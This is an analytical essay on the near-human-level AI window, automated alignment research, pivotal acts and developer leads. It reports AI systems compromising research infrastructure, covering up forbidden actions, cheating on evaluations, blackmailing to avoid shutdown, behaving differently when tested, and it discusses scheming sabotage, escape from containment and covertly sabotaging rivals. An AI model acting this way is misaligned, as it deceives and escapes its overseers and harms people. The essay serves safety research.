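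Suppose that after the research, the leader needs three months to build a stronger system, one month to align it for the task, and one month to carry out the act. These steps add five months to the research time. The combined plan takes 6.6 months if AI speeds up all the research, 8.8 months if 10% stays at human speed, and 11.1 months if 20% does. All three totals fit within a 12-month lead, though the last leaves less than a month to spare. None fits within a six-month lead.

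The leader would also have to decide early. With a 12-month lead, it must finish its research by the end of the seventh month to keep the option of an act. With a six-month lead, it would have to start building the stronger system after one month, before even the fastest version of the research was complete. In the 8.8-month version, the rival would be only about four months from the leader's original level when the act began, so it would have better tools for resisting than if the leader had acted at once.

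If the research system is already strong enough to restrain rivals, the combined plan would not have to take longer than automated research alone. The AIs could restrain rivals after the handoff, during the month reserved for them. Redwood Research mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries as one way for AIs to gain time. But the company would then be relying on the AIs' judgement about whether sabotage was justified, as well as on their ability to carry it out.

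If the research system isn't strong enough, the leader has to choose between more research and more capability. Redwood Research says that building an AI too capable for people to be confident it is aligned could sometimes reduce overall risk, because an AI that can slow others down might be needed urgently. A leader six months ahead could face this choice after one month of research. It would have to compare the danger of its own system with the danger of whatever its rivals would build, and it would probably know very little about either.

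## How long AI stays near human level before more dangerous systems follow

A leader that keeps developing at full speed has to finish its alignment research before its own more dangerous system is ready. The earlier example allowed three months for this. Nobody has measured how long the gap would really be, because no AI can yet do everything an expert researcher does. But several people have modelled it, and in the second half of 2026 the leading companies published figures on how much of their research AI already does.

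### How AI research done by AI shortens the window

Developers make AI more capable by using more chips and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. Extra chips take a long time to manufacture and install, but a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run. A very fast takeoff would therefore have to come mostly from better algorithms.

Suppose AI can do all the research on algorithms and takes four months to double their efficiency. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling is harder because the easy ideas are gone. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before but has twice as many researchers, the second takes three months and the third takes two and a quarter. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take just over 15 months. If each doubling instead needs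 three times as much work as the one before, ten of them take almost 38 years.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so doubling labour alone produces only about 41% more research. Under this model, each doubling in the 15-month example takes 6% longer than the last, and ten doublings take nearly four and a half years. The true figure could lie between 15 months and that, since better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need.

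This difference matters for a pivotal act. In the 15-month case, when the leader completes its tenth doubling, a rival six months behind on the same path has completed about three. The leader's software is then more than 100 times as efficient as the rival's, which might be enough to overpower everyone else. In the slower case, the rival is less than one doubling behind. The slower case is better for automated alignment research because the automated researchers have years to work before their successors become far more capable.

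### Chips, experiments and other brakes

The supply of chips may grow more slowly than in recent years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On current trends, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035.

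*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how such delays would affect AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would take. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But slower growth in computing power would barely lengthen a window that opens in 2027 and lasts a few months, because the company would mostly use chips it already had.

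Slow experiments are a more immediate limit. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up its own development. If 5% of that work stays at human speed, the whole process can't go more than 20 times as fast.

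A bottleneck that slows AI progress doesn't necessarily help alignment researchers, because it slows their work too. A three-month training run delays both capabilities and alignment research. Scarce chips might delay capabilities research more, because some alignment research uses existing models. But if people have to check the AI's results, alignment research probably slows more, because a new capabilities algorithm usually has a score that shows whether it works.

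A developer planning a pivotal act would gain less from these slowdowns, because they would also delay building a system strong enough for the act.

### Figures from inside the companies

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

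Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot verify much of the case, including the estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration.

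If the pace of progress doubled, AI would have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra points out that part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. Algorithms would therefore have to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because AI may not account for the whole acceleration. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the factor today at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

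By the same rough reasoning, if AI made researchers 100 times as fast, algorithms would improve ten times as fast and overall progress would be about six times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A dangerous successor that would have taken one year to reach from the human-level system at the old pace would then arrive in about two months, and one that would have taken five years would arrive in about ten months. Nobody knows how much progress separates the two systems, so even a perfect measurement of the pace wouldn't tell us how long AI would stay near human level.

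OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of activity for each working day by a person. But in the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

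In October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success rates varied widely around this average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference* (running a finished model).

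These success rates are hard to compare over time. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds the rates down. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success in the September figures and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could push those figures up.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between estimated and measured time horizons undermines forecasts of imminent superintelligence. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show, and 41 times as long as Google's data show. The time horizons projected in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long for both companies. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts imply.

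This is consistent with METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and an obvious test of success. AI could be improving very quickly at these tasks and much more slowly at the less clearly defined work around them. If so, full automation is further off than the benchmarks suggest. But algorithm research contains many well-specified tasks, so AI could still shorten the time it stays near human level, even before it can do the rest of a researcher's job.

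Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. Such help could matter a lot without speeding up the company's progress, for instance if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The October measurement is better evidence about the pace of progress than a remark in an interview.

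None of these companies has a system that can replace its researchers, so the period of near-human-level AI has not fully begun. A company planning automated alignment research can still use today's agents for well-specified safety work, which leaves less to do later. A company planning a pivotal act gets less from them, because it could hardly rely on agents that need this much steering for an act that nobody can rehearse.

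### Forecasts of how long the window lasts

People who study the same AI tools disagree about where they lead. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes some observers who expect AI research to accelerate rapidly and others who see AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

The 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* behind *AI 2027* divides takeoff into stages. A *superhuman coder* can do the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. A *superhuman AI researcher*, or SAR, can do the same for all of a researcher's job. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from each stage to the next by improving software alone, and then how much AI would speed this up. They acknowledged that the result depends on intuition, because there isn't enough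 evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Greenblatt was similarly uncertain in early 2025. He guessed that algorithms would become 100,000 to a million times as efficient within a year of full automation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same gain would take nine to eleven years. But Greenblatt also thought there was about a one-in-four chance that automation would barely speed up progress, mainly because the AI researchers would be waiting for chips.

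Early evidence suggested a slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was improving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one year between automated coding and superintelligence would become about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected companies to add chips and staff more slowly, which would lengthen this period further unless AI compensated for the slower growth.

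METR's report changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. Their forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 draws on several methods:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
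|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much each extra point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
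| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fitting the model to a slower speed-up in May 2026 as well moves the February date later.

Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep speeding up further improvements, which people disagree about. The 15-month case in the doubling example makes the same assumption.

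The closest thing to a forecast of this window is the gap between the forecast arrival dates of a SAR and of what Lifland and colleagues call *top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The midpoint of that range, 50%, puts its median arrival at the end of 2027. The gap is then about ten months if a SAR arrives in February 2027, as in their full model, or about four if it arrives in September. Subtracting dates like this is crude, because both forecasts are very uncertain and a late SAR would probably mean a late TED-AI too.

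If 10% of 24 months of alignment work stayed at human speed and the rest was sped up 15-fold, a company that kept developing at full speed could just finish within a four-month gap. If 20% stayed at human speed, it would need six months and could finish only within the longer gap. A leader that stopped developing could continue alignment work until its rival had gone through the same gap, so a six-month lead and a four-month gap would give it ten months before the rival built a TED-AI. In Lifland's modelling, companies could also lengthen the gap by one and a half to three months with a 60–90 day waiting period.

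A four-month gap between the first SAR and the first TED-AI would make a pivotal act both more feasible and more dangerous. A leader six months ahead would have a TED-AI two months before its rival had a SAR, so it might well have enough power to carry out the act. But it would have had only four months since its first SAR to make the TED-AI trustworthy, and Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align even a SAR.

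Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a poor record. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, which now looks much too late. Forecasts of how long AI will stay near human level deserve at least as much caution, because they depend on how two future systems differ.

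### Why danger may peak just above human level

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax is fairly low for the first human-level systems, rises as AI becomes mildly or moderately superintelligent, and then falls again. If he is right, work done while AI is near human level is relatively safe, but the hardest period follows immediately.

Cotton-Barratt thinks systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause a global catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base or run their own leading AI laboratory, because that takes a huge number of chips. They might secretly steer a company from inside, but its staff would be looking for this and could still shut them down. A moderately superintelligent system would have many more options, and its developers would still be learning how to align anything like it.

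By the time AI becomes strongly superintelligent, developers should know much more about how to make it safe. Earlier systems will have worked out a good deal of the theory, and people may have learned how to build minds that are safe by design and need little supervision. The safety tax, which is the extra effort needed to make a system safe, falls because safety methods are mature, even though the systems are more powerful than ever.

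The middle period is also when capabilities research is most likely to get ahead of safety research, because AI may have automated one and not the other. Capabilities research has clearer measures of success, and safety research may require philosophical judgement about which directions are safe, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate capabilities research first. Before this period, people still do enough of both kinds of research that neither can get very far ahead. Afterwards, AI can probably do either well, so the balance depends on how developers divide their chips.

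Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about any of this, and the predicted fall in the tax is the least certain part. A commenter on the argument gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence would be good enough at philosophy by default to avoid a catastrophic mistake, even if its developers had aligned it with their intentions. AI has tended to do best where answers are clearly right or wrong, so the tax could stay high if safety continues to require judgement that AI lacks.

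If the work needed to make AI safe peaks just above human level, automated alignment research has to do more than align the AI researchers. The handoff would put them in charge just as each new generation took more work to make safe. This is a reason to keep more time in reserve than Redwood Research's one month, or to use the window to make an agreed slowdown easier. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could help companies and governments coordinate before they reach the peak.

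A system strong enough for a pivotal act would probably already be at the capability level where the safety tax is highest. Its developers would have to bear that tax while racing to act before their rivals.

### Whether there is a human-level stage at all

AI systems have very uneven abilities, whereas the term *human-level window* suggests a single level of ability that rises through the human range and then above it. OpenAI's agents, for example, are good at monitoring training runs, poor at some kinds of software engineering and hardly used for high-level planning. By the time such a system matches people at the part of research it does worst, it may have been far better than them at other parts for years.

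The window therefore depends on whether AI becomes good at research before it becomes good at hacking. In 2026, hacking seems to have come first. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, a category in the company's safety policy. In October, its agents still couldn't complete most two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

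The window may still be open. OpenAI kept using Astra but moved it to more secure computers, which let the company contain more capable models. The restrictions cut the number of chips assigned to research on Astra-class models by 59% the following week, although teams used most of the freed chips for other models. Better defences can keep the window open, but the company has to install them before it knows exactly which dangerous ability will come next.

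Because AI abilities are uneven, it is also risky to wait for a SAR before starting serious alignment work. By definition, a SAR has no serious weakness in AI research, so it may already be superhuman at the computer skills it would need to escape. A company might do better to use AI for each part of alignment research as soon as AI becomes good at that part, even if AI learns the most important parts last.

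An AI with uneven abilities might be enough for a pivotal act. For example, a system that was superhuman at hacking but poor at long-term planning might be able to disable rivals' training runs while people planned the operation. Its weak planning would also make it less likely to pursue a scheme of its own. But its operators would have to predict how foreign governments and companies would respond, and they would be relying on a system that was best at breaking into the kind of computers used to contain it.

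## How much alignment research can be done and checked in that time

However long AI stays near human level, the research it does in that time is useful only if its developers can tell good results from bad ones. Otherwise, they have to ignore the work or trust it blindly. A developer planning a pivotal act has the same problem, because it needs to know that its alignment work succeeded before it uses the system.

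### What people can test and what they can only argue about

Carlsmith's milestone in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product), a phrase he borrows from Leike. He thinks it would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. It also doesn't require a handoff, because people could still check the AI's work.

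Some of that work is easy to check because it produces a number. If a new training method is supposed to make a model lie less, researchers can count the lies. Much of the rest is like ordinary science. Someone has to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what the results mean, but people who disagree can run another experiment to test their different predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it.

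Carlsmith is more worried about what he calls *conceptual research*, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Examples include working out which dangers to prepare for, choosing an overall strategy and combining many pieces of evidence into a case that a system is safe. People have a much weaker record here. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano and still couldn't work out who was right, even though both men were honest and human.

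Research can be very abstract without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity changed how physicists thought about space and time, but it made predictions they could test. Mathematical proofs are also fairly easy to check. But a proof that a system meets some formal definition of honesty doesn't show that the definition matches what people mean by honesty, and people would have to settle that by argument.

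How long the research takes depends heavily on how much of it nobody can test. In the earlier example, AI does 24 months of research 15 times as fast. Suppose a quarter of that research is conceptual work that can't be tested. If people have to do that quarter themselves, it takes them six months, and the AI needs another 1.2 months for the rest. The total of 7.2 months is longer than a six-month lead. If the AI instead does everything in 1.6 months, and people can check the conceptual part in a third of the time they would have needed to do it, the total is 3.6 months.

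Checking research can be much quicker than doing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, but those methods came with a score. If people have failed to settle an argument in ten years, a very good paper by an AI may not settle it in two months.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the testable research first and use it to get better at judging the rest. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether people judge better after hearing two AIs debate, or after AIs have broken a hard question into smaller ones. They could also study what happens inside a model when it answers honestly or dishonestly. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that they can't test, but he expects the full path to superintelligence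 to need some. If so, much of the work that is slowest to check will come late, when the company has the least time left.

### Bad judgement, scheming and too few resources

A company could have an AI capable of excellent alignment research and still get none from it. Carlsmith's main concerns are that people will misjudge the work, that the AI will be scheming, and that the company won't put enough resources into the project.

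People can misjudge an AI's alignment research even if the AI isn't working against them. The AI might learn to tell researchers what they like to hear or to cheat on their tests, or it might produce work that nobody knows how to assess. Researchers usually have reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get a paper right. They have less reason to believe this about an AI, so they have to check its work more carefully.

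Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face the same problem elsewhere. They can't automate medical research or product design without learning to judge it, so they will spend a lot of money on learning how. But they may succeed too late to help with alignment, and a mistake about alignment could do far more harm than a bad product.

A scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Carlsmith would prefer to avoid this by using AIs that don't pursue long-term goals, or by detecting and preventing scheming. As a last resort, and only temporarily, a company could use an AI that might be scheming for research that people can check very thoroughly. He says this option should scare people. It would be safest for research with strong experimental tests, because a saboteur has less room to mislead people who can rerun the experiments. He is unsure how much protection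 this gives, and wonders whether a team of Einsteins could have led physics astray while other physicists were watching for sabotage.

Ordinary shortages could also hinder automated alignment research. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts to grade its output. A company might also give the project too few chips or staff, or run out of time. Carlsmith's answer is just that companies have to do the work and make the time, which means holding back capabilities even after they have automated alignment research.

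### Whether a good enough researcher is already dangerous

Filan objected to OpenAI's 2023 plan on the grounds that an AI able to do creative alignment research might already be dangerous. Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of this argument in a passage Carlsmith quotes. He says that to solve alignment, an AI has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems fail. In his view, such an AI would know most of what it needed to defeat its developers. He thinks having an AI study only biology, to find ways to make people more intelligent, would be less dangerous, though he expects that would probably kill everyone too.

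Carlsmith also discusses Soares's concern that doing difficult research could lead an AI to realise it doesn't care about the goals its developers gave it. Researchers have to keep asking what they are trying to achieve and why, and a person who does this may realise that they don't care about what they thought they cared about. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the human-level window lasts little or no time, because an AI becomes able to do the most important work at about the time it becomes too dangerous to use.

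Carlsmith replies that a research field can have a long-term goal without every AI in the field having one. An AI that designs one experiment and then stops doesn't need to have the goal of solving alignment. He accepts that alignment involves more dangerous subjects than biology does. But companies already train their models on internet text that covers those subjects, and he thinks the extra risk of using the models for alignment research is worth taking.

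He also thought in 2025 that existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first models able to do expert research might be similar if they arrived soon. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This makes it harder to assume that the first automated researchers will be harmless, though it doesn't prove that the systems had long-term plans.

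The best evidence that weaker systems can help comes from an experiment in which one AI model trained a slightly more capable one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, with all of its alignment training, scored 72%.

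If each model can align a slightly more capable successor, a company might reach very capable systems without ever relying on one it doesn't trust. But the audit covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew about. A more capable model might fail in ways nobody has seen, and then the AI training it would have nothing to measure. The experiment shows that a fairly weak AI can do useful alignment work when people can specify what to fix, but Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about the problems people don't know how to specify.

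### What automated researchers have done so far

Most of Anthropic's experiments produce a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that doesn't. They chose two questions that researchers had already answered in papers not yet published, gave the agents the same questions, and asked the researchers to review what the agents wrote.

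| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher | Reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery | Answer an open research question and write a paper |
| AI effort | Nine agents for five days | Five agents for up to two days on each problem | Six days on each of two questions |
| Comparison | Two researchers for seven days | 28 researchers for up to eight hours each | The standard of a leading AI conference |
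| Result | Agents recovered 97% of the lost performance and people 23% | Agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people tried | The original researchers rejected both papers |
| What people still did | Built the tests and suggested directions | Chose the problems and built the tests | Posed the questions, fixed a software fault and extended the deadline |

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose what to try next. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. For all ten problems, the leading method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Having several tests to improve on mattered, because methods the agents developed against only one didn't carry over to others.

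The comparison with people favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company could afford a lot of searching.

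Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions, and it did much worse. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how to control the different characters a language model can take on. The other was about AI models for tables of data. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the engineering problems without help, but the reviewers gave their papers a two and a one on a scale from one to six.

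The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't have settled the matter. One agent had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours and stopped after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in its drafts, and it responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents reported their negative results honestly but didn't recognise when a question was still unanswered.

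Both agents also finished with more than half of their main budget unspent, so giving them more money probably wouldn't have helped much. This is a problem for estimates that value a month of lead by how many copies of an AI a company can run, because a thousand copies may not accomplish much more than one if they all stop too early.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A run with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, but companies have released stronger models since. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reported in late October that people still played a pivotal role when agents created new AI benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents were poor at locating the cheating in a piece of research.

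Human input seems to matter less once the goal is clear. Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from an expert's idea than when they chose their own. Wen and colleagues' agents did progress faster when each had a different broad direction, mainly because they otherwise tried similar things. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws in the tests.

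That will not be easy, because agents exploit flaws. Wen and colleagues did not predict how their agents would cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by luck. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

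Success on a small model also doesn't guarantee success on a large one. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, performance improved by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but a company with a short lead would have to spend time finding out.

Harder problems may also need slower experiments. An agent that gets a result every 30 minutes can make 1,440 attempts one after another in a month. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on something for three days, the agent can make only ten. Running attempts in parallel helps, but not when each one depends on the result of the last. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research more than capabilities research.

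### More research than people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much more text automated researchers could write than their human supervisors could read. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's computing power, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

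These ratios exaggerate the problem, because nobody supervises human researchers by reading their every thought. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper on each method before testing it. At an hour per paper, ten people could read all 1,601 in about four weeks, but they would have to trust that the papers were accurate. Chen and colleagues used a second AI to compare each paper with the agent's code, which helps only if that AI is reliable. Lermen points out that building a reliable AI overseer is one of the goals of alignment research.

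He also expects people to check less carefully once the first few results turn out to be right, as they do with other automated systems. Four weeks of reading is already a large part of a short lead, so they would be under pressure to skim.

It may also get harder to see how an AI reached its conclusions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

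An AI that isn't scheming could still mislead a careful reader. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all then at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. If training rewards an agent whenever human reviewers approve of its work, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice.

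Combining the results is also hard because their errors may be related. Suppose a company has ten tests, each with a 50% chance of missing a scheming system. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing them all. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems work, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every test useless, the chance is at least one in ten. Agents that are copies of the same model are especially likely to share a mistaken assumption, so a thousand papers from them may provide much less evidence than a thousand papers usually would.

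Science normally corrects such mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's work persuaded them otherwise. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. A company that wrongly concludes its next system is safe would have only months to notice, and it might not get another chance.

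### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Nobody can test a system in every situation it will face, so developers need training that also works in situations they didn't anticipate. They need this especially for a pivotal act, which they can't rehearse. The evidence on whether they have such training is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test that puts a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%.

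The researchers then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. A small set of these conversations brought the rate down to about 1%. Getting the same result with examples that resembled the test took 28 times as much data. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test did not improve results on such audits. A company in a hurry might still be tempted to train on near-copies to raise its score, but the model would still have the problem and the test would no longer reveal it.

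Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents describing how Claude should behave and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later stages of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns afterwards. Two models given the same alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

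The method doesn't always work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that in a similar experiment, the effects of reading about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about as well as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models and documents, which may explain the difference in results, and OpenAI thinks other versions of the method might work better. Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

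A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Lermen, Anthropic found internal signs of this in 29% of test transcripts from its Mythos Preview model, although the model mentioned being tested in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model behaved somewhat worse.

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* and formerly the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, has seen good behaviour fail to carry over to a new task in a much simpler case. He said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that a model at DeepMind had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but wrote racist poems when the team also trained it to write poetry.

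In the same interview, recorded in June 2026, Irving said that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan for superintelligence, which is to give their models a good character, have AI help to supervise AI, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects something to change once AI systems are more capable than the people supervising them. At that point, developers can still retry a failed capabilities experiment, since it only leaves them with a weak model, but they may not be able to retry an alignment experiment that fails badly enough.

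Irving wants companies to slow down now, while researchers find out which methods will still work above human level. A pause of even a few months might let companies use safer methods that are two to ten times slower, and so too slow to use in a race. His new organisation, Resolution, is using mathematics and small experiments to study problems that today's models are too weak to show. He thinks AI could speed up this work a lot, since it can already propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Even a proof that some method fails would help a company with a short lead, because it could drop that method before spending months on it.

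## How far ahead the leading developers are

The slower, safer methods Irving has in mind would need a few spare months. Without an agreement, some company would have to take those months out of its lead over its competitors, and no company publishes how long its lead is. Outsiders can compare the scores of released models, ask people in the industry or count chips, but they can't see most unreleased models.

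### Turning points into months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, a score of 174. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. At that rate, OpenAI would have matched Anthropic's score in March 2027.

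It took eight days. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have had nearly all of the new model when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The five-point gap was between Anthropic's newest public model and OpenAI's previous one, so it depended partly on which company had released a model most recently. By mid-November the models the two companies sold were about level, but the scores don't show whether their unreleased models were too.

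The conversion from points to months is also unreliable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that the best freely downloadable models are on average eight points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones. At the old trend of 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. Epoch's scores for the same model can differ too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 instead of 169, a difference of about two and a half months at the same rate. Counting the days between the releases of two models with equal scores is safer than dividing points by an average rate.

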